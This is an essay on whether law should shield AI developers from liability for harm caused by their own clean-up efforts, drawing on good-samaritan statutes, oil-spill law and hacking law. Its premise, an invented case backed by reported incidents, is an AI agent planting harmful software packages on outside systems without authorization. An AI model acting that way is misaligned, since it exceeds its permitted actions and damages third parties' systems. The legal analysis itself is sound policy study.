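# Legal immunity for AI developers that act to contain or repair harm, and whether they must continue

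## What remedial immunity would do

Remedial immunity would protect the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system from lawsuits over its own repair work. When a deployed system causes harm, the developer can often shut it down, patch it, warn the people affected or help them clean up. These actions can also go wrong, as when a patch knocks out a hospital's computers, and the developer may then be sued over the repair as well as the original harm. The immunity would bar the suit over the repair, subject to exceptions. A related question is whether a developer that begins a repair must continue it. Both questions have long arisen in the law of rescue, where American legislatures have passed "good-samaritan" statutes, which limit the liability of people who help when they have no duty to.

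The subject became pressing for AI developers in October 2026, when a White House task force told them to disclose incidents at once and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A company under that pressure will want to know what it risks by acting.

The following example is invented. A developer deploys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers in many steps with little supervision. The agent leaves a harmful software package on 15 outside systems, each with a different owner. The developer finds out, and its engineers remove the package from nine of them. One of those nine removals crashes a server at a clinic, which loses $2 million. The developer then stops, and the package stays on the other six systems. (Real events have come close: in May 2026 an attack with hundreds of packages hit the software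 registry RubyGems, and independent researchers later tied it to OpenAI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright (2026), in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*.)

### Three disputes from one clean-up

All 15 owners may have a claim for the original harm, meaning whatever the package itself did to their systems. They would argue that the developer should have built, tested or supervised its agent better. It is uncertain whether they would win. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds that existing law may have no clear-cut answer for this sort of harm. Remedial immunity would not affect these claims.

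The clinic's complaint is different because the removal itself caused its $2 million loss. The package might otherwise have sat on its server for months without doing anything. Remedial immunity applies only to this kind of loss, called added harm, which is new damage that the remedial action causes. If the immunity applies, the clinic bears the $2 million itself or claims it from its insurer.

Suppose that a week later the package wipes the records of one of the six owners whose systems the developer never reached. That owner can still sue for the original harm, but may also argue that the developer, having started to clean up, had to either finish or give notice that it was stopping, so that the owner could hire someone else. In legal terms, the developer's start was an undertaking, meaning help or protection that a person has begun or promised, and an undertaking can create a duty of care.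 A no-duty clause blocks this argument by providing in the statute that neither acting nor receiving protection for acting creates an obligation to act further.

A law could settle each of these disputes differently, even though they all involve the same company and the same package. It could excuse the developer from liability for the clinic's server and still require it to finish the work, or it could let the developer stop at any time and still make it pay for any damage it caused.

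### Negligence, and four ways of limiting it

The clinic would most likely sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss is of a kind that courts compensate. The clinic might show that the engineers never checked whether any other program on the server depended on the package, that a competent engineer would have checked, that the server crashed as a result, and that the crash cost the clinic $2 million.

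The common law (the body of rules that judges have built up through cases) does not oblige anyone to rescue a stranger, but anyone who chooses to help must use due care, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008). Once the developer has gone into the clinic's server, it owes a duty of care there, whether or not it owed one before. Shannon's survey of the early laws, *Good Samaritan Statutes* (1964), notes that a sudden emergency counts in judging whether a rescuer's choice was reasonable. Engineers rushing to stop a package that spreads by the hour could therefore defend their choices on that ground even without a statute, but they would have to do so in court, perhaps before a jury.

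An immunity removes that exposure. Where it applies, the clinic can prove all four elements and still recover nothing.

Lawyers use three related terms, sometimes loosely. One is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove, and which defeats the claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. Immunities for rescuers usually take this form in court. Justice Poché (1991) considered one in *Perkins v. Howard*, a California appeal. At the hospital's request, Dr Howard had left his office to help a colleague with a hip replacement after the assistant fell ill. The patient came out of surgery with numbness and pain in her leg and sued him. The court called the statutory immunity a "complete defense", but Dr Howard had to show that he was a licensed physician, that he gave emergency medical care at another physician's request for complications of that physician's earlier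 care, that he acted in good faith, and that he had no existing duty of professional care to the patient. A genuine factual dispute on any of these points would have kept the patient's claim from being dismissed before trial, but she had none, and the doctor won. A developer with a similar immunity would carry a similar burden against the clinic, and doubt about any element could send the case to trial.

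Legislatures can also take defences away. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analyses a 2025 state bill that prohibits defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that defence, a developer is still liable only if the plaintiff proves negligence or some other wrong.

A safe harbour is protection that a person earns by taking steps the law lists in advance. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give an AI developer immunity if it publishes certain documents about its product before deployment and keeps them current. The immunity would cover liability for the product's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses it in serving a client. A provision like this is both a safe harbour, because the developer must take the listed steps to qualify,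 and an immunity, because it protects the developer from liability.

A damages cap protects the defendant less than any of these, because the defendant stays liable and the law limits only the amount owed. If a statute capped damages for remedial action at $250,000, the clinic would win its case but collect only an eighth of its loss.

### Where good-samaritan statutes came from

Under the common law, a passer-by had no duty to help a bleeding man but could be sued for bandaging him badly, because judges cared more about harmful acts than about failures to act. California passed the first statute to address this in 1959. It protected physicians from civil damages for acts or omissions in emergency care they gave "in good faith" at the scene of an emergency. By Shannon's count, 28 states had such laws within about five years, and in 1963 alone 32 states considered new bills or amendments.

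The legislatures wanted doctors to stop at accidents without fear of a malpractice suit. Yet Shannon found no reported case about a physician's malpractice in emergency treatment outside the office or hospital, and concluded that the threat of suits, rather than suits themselves, had driven the legislation. As Shannon acknowledges, this inference assumes that some of the trials, had there been any, would have been appealed and therefore reported. LSU Law's *Good Samaritan Laws* is harsher, blaming a "pervasive myth of liability" that gives some physicians an excuse not to help. On either account the statutes were a response to fear, and a legislature can reasonably respond to fear if it keeps people from helping. But it should still check whether the fear exists and whether a statute changes what people do.

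The 28 early statutes shared little beyond the basic idea. Nineteen covered only medical practitioners and, in some states, nurses; nine covered anyone. Thirteen withheld protection for gross or wilful negligence, roughly meaning extreme or deliberate carelessness, and thirteen others had no such limit. Most required the helper to act without pay. Mississippi protected only those who used reasonable care, which gave doctors no new protection, since a person who uses reasonable care is not negligent.

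Small differences in an immunity's wording could decide a case decades later. In *Van Horn v. Watson*, a woman named Lisa Torti pulled a passenger from a crashed car because, she testified, she feared that it would catch fire or blow up. The passenger was left paralysed and sued Torti, alleging that being pulled from the car had caused the paralysis. Torti relied on a California statute that protected any person who "renders emergency care at the scene of an emergency". The trial judge thought that this plainly covered her. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that "emergency care" meant medical care, because the provision sat among laws on emergency medical services, and Torti did not claim to have given any. The court did not find her negligent, but she would now have to contest the claim on its merits. The case shows drafters that a court may read a generally worded protection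 for rescuers narrowly, although the legislature has since amended this provision, as the California Attorney General notes.

### A specimen clause

A remedial immunity for AI developers would have to settle the points on which those statutes differed, and some others that rarely come up in roadside emergencies. The sample below is an illustration and has no official standing. In it, "original harm" means harm that the AI system itself causes, and "added harm" means new harm that remedial action causes.

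1. Eligible persons. The developer of an AI system may claim this protection, and so may anyone who acts for the developer or at its request. The developer may claim it even where its own system caused the original harm.
2. Protected acts. The protection covers acts that an eligible person takes in good faith, after a harm or threat from the system appears, in order to contain it, repair it or warn those affected. An eligible person is not liable for added harm that such an act causes.
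3. Fault exception. The protection does not extend to added harm that an eligible person causes intentionally or recklessly.
4. No-duty clause. Neither taking a protected act nor receiving this protection obliges an eligible person to take any further act.
5. Preserved claims. All claims for original harm survive, as do all duties to act that arise from another law, a contract or a government order. A claimant may not recover added harm as part of a claim for original harm.

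The second sentence of part 1 departs furthest from the roadside model. California courts had read the state's good-samaritan statutes to protect only helpers who owed the victim no prior duty. Poché doubted that the legislature intended this condition, because it appears nowhere in the statutes, but he accepted it for the purposes of the case. A developer whose own agent planted the package could easily fail to meet that condition. A legislature that wants to protect that developer should do so expressly.

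Part 2 names containment, repair and warning because of what happened to Torti. If the clause protected "emergency response" instead, people would argue over whether that covered deleting a file from a clinic's server two weeks after the agent put it there.

Under part 3, whether the clinic can recover its $2 million depends on what the engineers knew. Recklessness here means disregarding a known or obvious serious risk that could easily have been reduced. If the engineers simply overlooked the other program that needed the package, they were at most careless, and the clinic recovers nothing. If they had seen the same removal crash a test machine and still skipped a five-minute backup, the immunity no longer applies and the clinic can bring its negligence claim.

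Part 4 covers a developer's decision to leave the six remaining systems. The older statutes may not protect that decision. They cover "omissions" as well as acts, and stopping is an omission of a sort, but California's 1959 law covered omissions *in rendering* care. That wording fits forgetting a bandage better than deciding to leave, so a developer that stopped after assessing the tenth system would not want to depend on it.

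The last sentence of part 5 prevents the clinic from recovering the $2 million as part of the original harm. A person who injures another generally must also pay for any further harm from ordinary medical treatment, even if the treatment was careless, because the injury made the treatment necessary. Without this provision, the clinic could argue by analogy that there would have been no package without the agent, and no removal without the package. If courts accepted this, the immunity would be worth little to the developer it was written for. But the provision leaves the clinic with a large loss from an episode it did nothing to start, and a legislature might well decide that this is too much to ask.

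A web search and a news search on 4 December 2026 found no AI statute or bill, in force or pending, with a clause of this kind, though an obscure one may exist. The immunities that legislators have proposed for AI, including those in the U.S. Senate's RISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, concern the original harm instead. *SB3444* would shield developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. Several federal bills would add liability, including the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

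## Whether a developer repairing its own system's harm is a volunteer

Good-samaritan laws are written for helpers who were free to walk away. A developer whose own agent has planted a harmful package on other people's servers may not have that freedom. If it already owes the owners a clean-up, excusing it for careless work seems to benefit the developer at the expense of the clinic that lost $2 million.

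Part 1 of the specimen clause overrides this objection without giving a reason to reject it. The strength of the objection depends on what tort law requires of people who create a danger and discover it afterwards, and on how far that law applies to AI developers.

### Duties after creating a danger

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, and American courts often rely on them to state the law. Section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. Under § 37 of the newer Restatement (Third), someone whose conduct has not created a risk of harm to another person generally owes that person no duty of care. An engineer at an unconnected company who notices the package on the clinic's server could therefore keep quiet, even if a one-line email would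 save the clinic's records.

The rule is different for someone who did create the risk. Under § 321 of the Second Restatement, a person who does something and later realises, or should realise, that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must use reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if the act looked safe at the time. Section 322 applies a similar rule to someone who has injured another person and made them helpless. The Third Restatement combines the two in § 39. A person whose earlier conduct, even if not wrongful, creates a continuing risk of physical harm characteristic of that conduct must use reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm. For example, a driver who blamelessly skids on black ice and knocks a pole into the road must use reasonable care to keep other cars from hitting it.

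This makes it harder for a developer to claim that it is a volunteer. It might take every reasonable precaution in building, testing and supervising its agent and still find packages on 15 systems. A court might excuse it for the deployment but still hold that it owed reasonable care from the moment it knew, or should have known, about the packages. That duty would probably require it at least to shut the agent down and tell the systems' owners.

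But the prior-conduct rule concerns physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to land or tangible things. Much of the harm that software does is financial, and it is unsettled whether wiped records count as physical damage. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and that it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone under existing doctrine, because the developer owed no duty to prevent that sort of loss. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

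If that developer went on to refund the customer or reverse the transfers, the law might well treat it as a volunteer. The same company could therefore have a duty to repair the harm when its agent breaks a machine but not when its agent empties an account, which is hard to defend in principle. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if the agents were legal persons. The proposal concerns release, but a court that accepted it would find it awkward to hold that the developer could then do nothing as the losses mounted, and fewer developers would count as volunteers.

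Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. The prior-conduct rule could make this worse, since the duty depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A company that keeps poor records of what its agents do can more easily deny that it knew. The rule also covers what a developer "should realise", but this helps a plaintiff only if a court finds that a reasonable developer would have checked.

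### Warnings after a sale

Product sellers have a more specific duty. Under § 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller or distributor must warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk, whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, whether it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

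A developer that runs its model on its own servers would have trouble arguing that it could not find the people to warn. Unlike a toaster manufacturer, which rarely knows who owns its toasters, the developer knows who its customers are, and it may be able to tell from its logs which 15 systems the agent touched.

Section 10 covers only products, however, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI model is one. The classification matters because a service provider is generally liable only for carelessness, while a product seller can be liable for some defects even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, treating its app as a product for part of the case, but the parties have since agreed to settle.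 Ramakrishnan thinks the argument for calling models products is weaker than many scholars suppose. Even where courts treat models as products, product liability may not cover models that a company uses only internally, stolen models, or many of the models that developers give away.

A developer not covered by § 10 may still owe a warning under the prior-conduct rule, at least where the danger is physical. A developer covered by § 10 owes only a warning. Courts rarely require a seller to recall or repair its product unless the government orders a recall or the seller voluntarily undertakes one. So the developer in the example had to warn the clinic about the package, but it is much less clear that it had to send an engineer.

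### Blaming the agent

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming its autonomy for the harm. A developer therefore could not argue that, because the agent chose to install the packages without being told to by an employee, the company was a bystander whose own conduct did not create the danger. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

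The developer could still argue, for instance, that nobody could have foreseen its agent leaving software on a clinic's server. But in California it cannot claim to be a stranger to the harm by describing the agent as independent. This bar may also apply to the repair. If the developer sends a second agent to remove the software and that agent crashes the clinic's server, the developer has "used" AI that allegedly caused a harm, and it could not blame the crash on the second agent's autonomy.

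### Who counts as a helper at an oil spill

When Congress rewrote the law on oil spills in 1990, it had to decide how to treat people who help clean up a danger alongside the company that created it. The immunity it gave them is in the Clean Water Act, at 33 U.S.C. § 1321(c)(4), and has three parts.

Subparagraph (A) protects any "person" from liability for removal costs or damages resulting from acts or omissions "in the course of rendering care, assistance, or advice" on a spill. The help must be consistent with the National Contingency Plan, the federal government's standing plan for spills, or follow directions from the President. In practice, the federal on-scene coordinator gives those directions.

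Subparagraph (B) removes the protection for personal injury and wrongful death, and for helpers who act with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Most importantly here, it also removes the protection for a "responsible party", usually the owner or operator of the ship or facility that spilled the oil.

Subparagraph (C) then makes the responsible party liable for whatever costs and damages a helper escapes under (A). Suppose a contractor skimming oil carelessly rams a marina's dock and does $200,000 of damage. The contractor owes nothing, and the marina collects from the shipowner. As vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Good Samaritans* explains, the immunity is meant to let injured parties still recover in full, in keeping with the principle that the polluter pays. But the marina can't recover from the contractor, which would matter if the shipowner went bankrupt. The text of (C) also leaves open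 whether the marina must first prove that the contractor was careless, and anyone borrowing the provision for AI would want to settle that.

Congress wanted responders to act quickly, and the conference report on the 1990 amendments warned that exposure to liability could deter vessel operators, clean-up contractors and clean-up cooperatives from "prompt, aggressive response" (quoted in *In re: Oil Spill*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2012). The fear may have been exaggerated, as it was with roadside doctors. A commentator in Marine Link, a shipping trade publication, knew of no reported case in which a court had held anyone but the responsible party liable for damage from a response, though the threat of suits still caused worry and legal expense.

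The same fear could deter a shipowner, but Congress had other ways to make shipowners act, so it had little need to offer the spiller immunity. *Elements of liability*, a section of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, makes each responsible party liable for removal costs and damages from the spill. An owner or operator must respond immediately, and one that disobeys a removal order without sufficient cause faces civil penalties. A responsible party that refuses reasonable cooperation also loses its statutory defences and the cap on its liability.

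Under this scheme, if the developer in the invented example hired a security firm to remove the packages and the firm crashed the clinic's server through ordinary carelessness, the firm would owe nothing and the developer would owe $2 million. If the developer's own engineers did the work, the developer would have no immunity. In both cases the clinic could claim its loss from the developer, whereas under the specimen clause it could claim from nobody. A Tennessee law, which PocketLaw reproduces as *Exemption From Liability for Cleanups Related to National Contingency Plan*, has the same exclusion and transfer of liability.

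### The Deepwater Horizon clean-up

The scheme had its largest test after 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a leak that lasted 87 days. BP, which operated the well, was the responsible party. The response involved thousands of people, about 1.8 million gallons of chemical dispersant and more than 3.8 million feet of floating barrier. Clean-up workers, boat crews and coastal residents later sued over harm from the response itself, and Judge Carl Barbier of the federal court in New Orleans had to decide who could be liable for it.

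Barbier dealt first with the claims against Nalco, which made the dispersant. The plaintiffs alleged rashes, breathing trouble and other injuries from exposure to oil and dispersant. The statutory immunity did not cover these claims because it excludes personal injury, but he dismissed them in 2012, ruling that they conflicted with federal law. Congress had put the on-scene coordinator in charge of the whole response, and the coordinator had authorised the dispersant. Barbier reasoned that if Nalco had to pay, a dispersant maker might refuse or hesitate to supply its product at the next spill, and the coordinator would lose a tool that federal law expressly provides for. He noted that shortages were a real problem, as the coordinator had twice written to ask Nalco's suppliers to make more ingredients available.

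Barbier next considered the contractors who had sprayed dispersant and collected oil. In a draft ruling in *In re: Oil Spill* (January 2016), he relied on an old doctrine under which private firms share the government's immunity when they do what it has validly directed them to do. He added that suits might make responders "think twice" about joining other clean-ups. In February he dismissed most of the claims. Maritime Reporter (2016) welcomed the decision as the end of a worry that had "haunted" responders since Congress passed the immunity, because the statute's exceptions for personal injury and gross negligence had left them exposed to such suits.

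Barbier's *In re: Oil Spill* order of August 2016 dismissed nine of the eleven remaining plaintiffs. The other two had sued DRC Emergency Services, a contractor. One case concerned Nathan Fitzgerald, who had worked on boats recovering oil-soaked barriers and later died; his parents blamed his leukaemia on exposure during the work. His father swore that DRC had given him no protective equipment, although federal safety requirements for the job called for at least a protective apron, sleeves or trousers. The other plaintiff, a boat owner, said that DRC's representatives had told him not to wear any protective equipment. Barbier refused to dismiss either claim against DRC. The company's legal protection depended on following federal directions, and there was a real dispute about whether it had done so in Fitzgerald's case and whether the requirement to supply equipment had applied to it in the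 boat owner's.

BP got no such protection. Thousands of anchors had held the floating barriers in place, and when the crews finished, they could not find or retrieve about 1,700 of them. In July 2011, after several studies, the on-scene coordinator decided that leaving these anchors to decay would be best for the environment. In 2013, Louisiana ordered BP to remove them. BP refused, sued, and won a ruling that the coordinator's decision amounted to a ban on removal. Then, nearly five years after the spill, an oyster boat's rake caught on two unmarked anchors and the boat stopped abruptly. Three people aboard sued BP for failing to remove or mark the anchors, saying they had been hurt.

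In *Winkler v. BP Exploration & Production* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, BP argued that it could not be liable for obeying the coordinator. A similar argument had worked for Nalco and the contractors, but BP's failed because BP was a responsible party. Barbier cited the exclusion in subparagraph (B) and the transfer of liability in (C), and concluded that Congress intended parties like BP to pay for damage from a response even when the government had directed it. He allowed the three injured people to go on with their claims, without finding that BP had been negligent. An earlier settlement had released the boat owner's and lessee's claims for property damage.

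*Winkler* is hard on BP. One federal court had read the coordinator's decision as forbidding BP to remove the anchors, and another then let a claim proceed that BP should have removed or marked them. The best defence of the result is that somebody had to bear the loss, and BP deserved less sympathy than an oyster crew because Barbier had already found that its recklessness helped cause the blowout. On the same logic, a developer that released an emergency patch on a regulator's instructions would pay for the losses of hospitals that the patch knocked offline, while the contractors who installed it would not.

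The litigation also exposes a flaw in how liability is transferred. Subparagraph (C) transfers only the liability that helpers escape under (A), and (A) never covered personal injury. When Barbier protected Nalco and the contractors from injury claims on other grounds, (C) did not automatically transfer those claims to BP. The injured workers had to rely on a separate settlement or sue BP in the ordinary way. If an AI statute transfers liability, it should transfer all the liability that helpers escape, including under any protection that judges add later.

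### The weaker rule for hazardous waste

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA) covers hazardous substances. The Clean Water Act immunity does not apply to a response under CERCLA (Marine Link, 2022), so helpers depend on CERCLA's § 107(d). That provision protects people who give care, assistance or advice in line with the National Contingency Plan or at an on-scene coordinator's direction. Private helpers are still liable for ordinary negligence, while state and local governments responding to an emergency at someone else's facility are liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

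CERCLA's immunity in § 107(d) leaves negligence claims intact, but it is still useful because CERCLA can impose liability without fault. Someone who takes charge of a leaking site or hauls away its drums risks becoming liable for the contamination, and § 107(d) removes some of that risk. An AI developer sued over a bad patch will mostly face negligence claims, so a copy of the CERCLA rule would give it almost no protection, much like the early Mississippi statute that protected only careful doctors.

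CERCLA also excludes polluters from its immunity, but it does so through a savings provision rather than a clause like (C). The provision leaves unchanged the liability of those already responsible for the release. When Congress created permits for cleaning up abandoned mines in 2024, it likewise limited them to parties that had not caused the pollution.

### Four developers

An AI statute on the oil-spill model would have to define the responsible party, and AI systems often pass through several companies. In the example, four companies might help right after the agent leaves its packages.

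The question is easy when the same company built and ran the agent. Its conduct created the risk, California law stops it from blaming the agent, and it would be a responsible party under any sensible definition. It is a volunteer only when it gives more help than reasonable care requires or addresses kinds of loss that negligence law does not cover.

Suppose that one company built a base model, a general-purpose model for others to adapt, and a second company retrained it, removed some safeguards and deployed the agent. The second company is plainly responsible. Whether the first is responsible under § 39 would depend on whether planting harmful software is a characteristic risk of releasing that base model or only of what the second company did to it. California's AB 316 leaves room for the first company to argue that the second was at fault, because a defendant may still offer evidence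 of another's comparative fault. Oil law is stricter. Under *Defenses to liability*, published by govinfo, a responsible party can avoid liability by proving that it took due care and that a third party was the sole cause, but generally not if the third party acted in connection with a contract between them. The two AI companies would almost certainly have a contract, if only a licence. A legislature that copied the oil rule could therefore make a base-model developer pay for repairs to a system it had never seen, so it would do better to make responsibility depend on how much the base model contributed to the harm.

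An open-weight developer publishes its model's numerical weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. It may have created the risk just as the first company did, and Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is broad enough to cover careless open releases. But it cannot shut the agent down or patch copies it does not control, and it may not know who has them. Reasonable care can require only what is possible, which may be only a public warning and a corrected version of the model. If the developer also writes a free tool to find and remove the packages, and the tool crashes the clinic's server, it has a better claim to good-samaritan treatment than the company that ran the agent, because it probably did not owe anyone the tool. An exclusion for all responsible parties might still apply to both.

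The last company is an unrelated laboratory that recognises the package and offers to help remove it. It owes no duty to help under § 314, so it is a volunteer in the full sense. The common law would still hold it to reasonable care once it started, which gives it the same reason to hesitate as the roadside doctor. A rule like the one for oil spills would protect it and leave the clinic to seek compensation from the responsible developer. But the oil-spill immunity requires the helper to follow a national plan or an official's directions. A legislature would need to provide a similar source of direction for AI, or else protect helpers who act on their own judgment and accept that some will judge badly.

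### Doing more than the law requires

A party responsible for harm can still do more than it owes. A court might decide that the developer in the example satisfied its duty by shutting the agent down and sending the 15 owners clear instructions for removing the package. Working on nine servers would then go beyond that duty. It might also be the most valuable thing the developer did, because a small clinic with no security staff gets little help from written instructions.

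A legislature could try to protect only this extra help. That would fit the good-samaritan tradition, but it would probably not work, mainly because it would be hard to prove which help was extra. What reasonable care required is usually the main dispute in a negligence case, so the developer would have to argue much of that case to establish the immunity that was supposed to spare it from doing so. To win the immunity, its lawyers would also have to argue that the clean-up was optional, while in the suits over the original harm they would want to present the same clean-up as what a responsible company does. And the engineers deciding whether to touch the clinic's server could not know whether the immunity would cover their work.

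It would be clearer if the statute listed what a developer owes, such as shutting down the system, notifying the victims it can identify and keeping its logs, and then protected work beyond that. EU law will move toward such a list when its delayed rules for high-risk AI systems apply, since they require providers to take corrective action. But the acts a developer owes can cause further harm too. Shutting down the system might halt the work of a thousand customers who were using it safely. This kind of list would leave the developer unprotected when it most needs to act fast.

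Oil law avoids the problem because its protection doesn't depend on what the responsible party owed. It protects the other helpers, makes the responsible party pay, and uses orders and penalties to make that party act. AI developers are under less pressure to act. The White House task force has told them to remedy harm quickly, but much of the legal pressure on them still comes from possible suits over the original harm. Where those suits are likely to succeed, a developer has its own reason to clean up, because every package it leaves behind may add to the damages it owes. It may then accept the risk of crashing a server even without immunity.

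If suits over the original harm are likely to fail, perhaps because the losses are purely financial, the developer gains little by helping and risks a new claim if the help goes wrong. It is also much closer to being a volunteer. The good-samaritan argument for remedial immunity is therefore strongest for developers that the law does not hold responsible for the original harm, but part 1 of the specimen clause extends well beyond them. A legislature could narrow part 1 by withholding protection from any developer later found liable for the original harm. But engineers would then have to decide within hours whether to help, without knowing whether the developer would be protected, because a court might take years to decide liability.

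## Which remedial acts need protection, and from what claims

Those engineers' legal risk depends on what they do. They can shut down a model on the developer's own servers without anyone's permission. If they delete a file from a clinic's server without the clinic's permission, they may be committing a crime, and immunity from lawsuits would not protect them from prosecution.

### Withdrawing a model or cutting off access

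The least intrusive remedy is to withdraw a hosted model or roll it back to an earlier version. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer changes nothing that belongs to anyone else, but customers who rely on the model can still lose money. Suppose a delivery company plans its routes with the same model that powers the rogue agent. The developer withdraws the model, the vans stand idle for a day, and the company loses $300,000. The company would probably sue for breach of contract, since it paid for a service it did not receive. Its chances would be poor, because developers' terms commonly allow them to suspend a service for safety reasons and limit what they owe, often to the fees the customer paid over the past year. A negligence claim would be no easier to win, because the loss is purely financial.

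A withdrawal can also injure people who never agreed to those terms. If a hospital uses the model to sort emergency calls and has no backup, withdrawing the model may cause an ambulance to reach a patient too late. The patient can sue the developer for negligence, although the developer would answer that the hospital should have had a backup. Remedial immunity would remove the patient's claim.

The specimen clause leaves unclear whether the delivery company can recover its $300,000 from the developer. Under part 2 the developer is not liable for added harm, which seems to include that loss. But part 5 preserves duties to act that arise from a contract, and a promise to keep a service running 99.9% of the time arguably creates one. A legislature would do better to exclude contract claims from the immunity, because the delivery company, unlike the patient, could agree with the developer in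 advance on who bears the cost of a shutdown.

Revoking access is more selective. The developer suspends one account, or cancels the passwords and keys that an agent is using. This is most likely to harm an innocent customer whose account looked suspicious. That customer's claim would again be mainly in contract, and possibly in defamation if the developer told others that the customer was behind an attack. The developer can cancel only the credentials it issued. If an agent has obtained another company's keys, that company has to cancel them, so the developer's most useful step may be to warn that company quickly.

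### Patches

A patch changes software on the customer's own machine, usually through an update channel that the customer agreed to when installing the product. The developer doesn't need to ask permission again and can reach millions of machines in an hour, so a mistake can do widespread damage. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. That update was routine, but an emergency patch goes through the same channel and usually gets less testing.

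Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court for negligence and computer trespass over a faulty software update in July 2024. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates but received this one anyway. In May 2025 the judge let the trespass claim go forward, so a customer's general agreement to receive updates may not settle whether it agreed to a particular one.

The tort of trespass to chattels, which protects movable property from interference, could also apply to a patch. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that unwelcome electronic messages are not a trespass to chattels if they neither damage the computer nor impair its functioning. Under that test, a customer has no trespass claim over an unwanted patch that works properly, but might have one if the patch crashes the machine.

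The immunity would probably matter most for patches. The developer's contract limits what its customers can recover, but many of the people a bad patch hurts are those customers' patients or passengers, who never agreed to the contract.

### Warnings

A warning can cause harm without altering anyone's computer, because people act on it and it may be wrong. A factory that shuts down for two days over a false alarm might sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that harms someone who relies on it. A company that the developer wrongly names as compromised might sue for defamation. A warning that includes personal information could lead to a privacy claim. So could preparing the warning, because the developer may have to search records containing other people's data to find out whom to warn. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*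 describes a search through roughly 50 petabytes of data, which had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations by 1 October 2026.

False reassurance can do more damage than a false alarm. If the developer wrongly tells a clinic that the agent took no passwords, the clinic may not change them. Yet early warnings will often contain mistakes of this kind, and a developer that waits until it is certain may warn people too late. This is a good reason to protect honest mistakes in warnings, especially since the developer can correct them with a second message. Congress accepted a similar argument in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that share technical data about threats.

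### Entering someone else's computer

In the invented example, the engineers removed the package from nine outside systems. Whether the owners let them in matters a great deal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Act, at 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it, and it covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Causing damage and loss through that access is a further offence, even if the intruder was careful. The Act exempts the authorised work of law enforcement, but not private companies that break in to help.

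An engineer who enters without the clinic's invitation may face prosecution even after taking every precaution. That engineer may therefore be in more trouble than an invited one whose carelessness exposes the developer to a negligence claim.

The clean-up could be easier to prosecute than the original break-in. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law, since criminal liability generally depends on a person's state of mind. Legal experts also find intent and knowledge hard to prove in these cases, according to McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* Nobody at the developer may have meant the agent to enter the clinic's server, but the engineers who go in afterwards know whose server it is and mean to enter it.

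Prosecutors might well decline to charge developers who act to contain or repair harm. In 2022 the U.S. Justice Department told its lawyers not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, which it defined to include correcting a security flaw. But a charging policy is not a defence in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or anyone who sues.

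In an emergency, tort law allows a person to interfere with someone else's goods without permission when this reasonably appears necessary to prevent serious harm, unless the person acts for the owner's benefit and knows that the owner objects (Restatement (Second) of Torts § 263). Someone who acts for their own or a third party's benefit must still pay for any damage. A developer that deletes the package to protect the clinic's records has a reasonable claim to this excuse. If it does so mainly to keep the package from spreading to other companies, it may have to pay for the crashed server. In either case, the developer could not safely assume that this tort excuse would defeat a charge under the CFAA.

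The developer's simplest option is to ask the system's owner for consent. Consent makes the access authorised, as long as the engineers stay within its limits. Permission to delete a package, for example, does not include permission to read patient records. The developer can also ask the owner to sign a release, which is a promise not to sue over the repair. With a valid release, the developer has much less need for immunity from that owner's claims.

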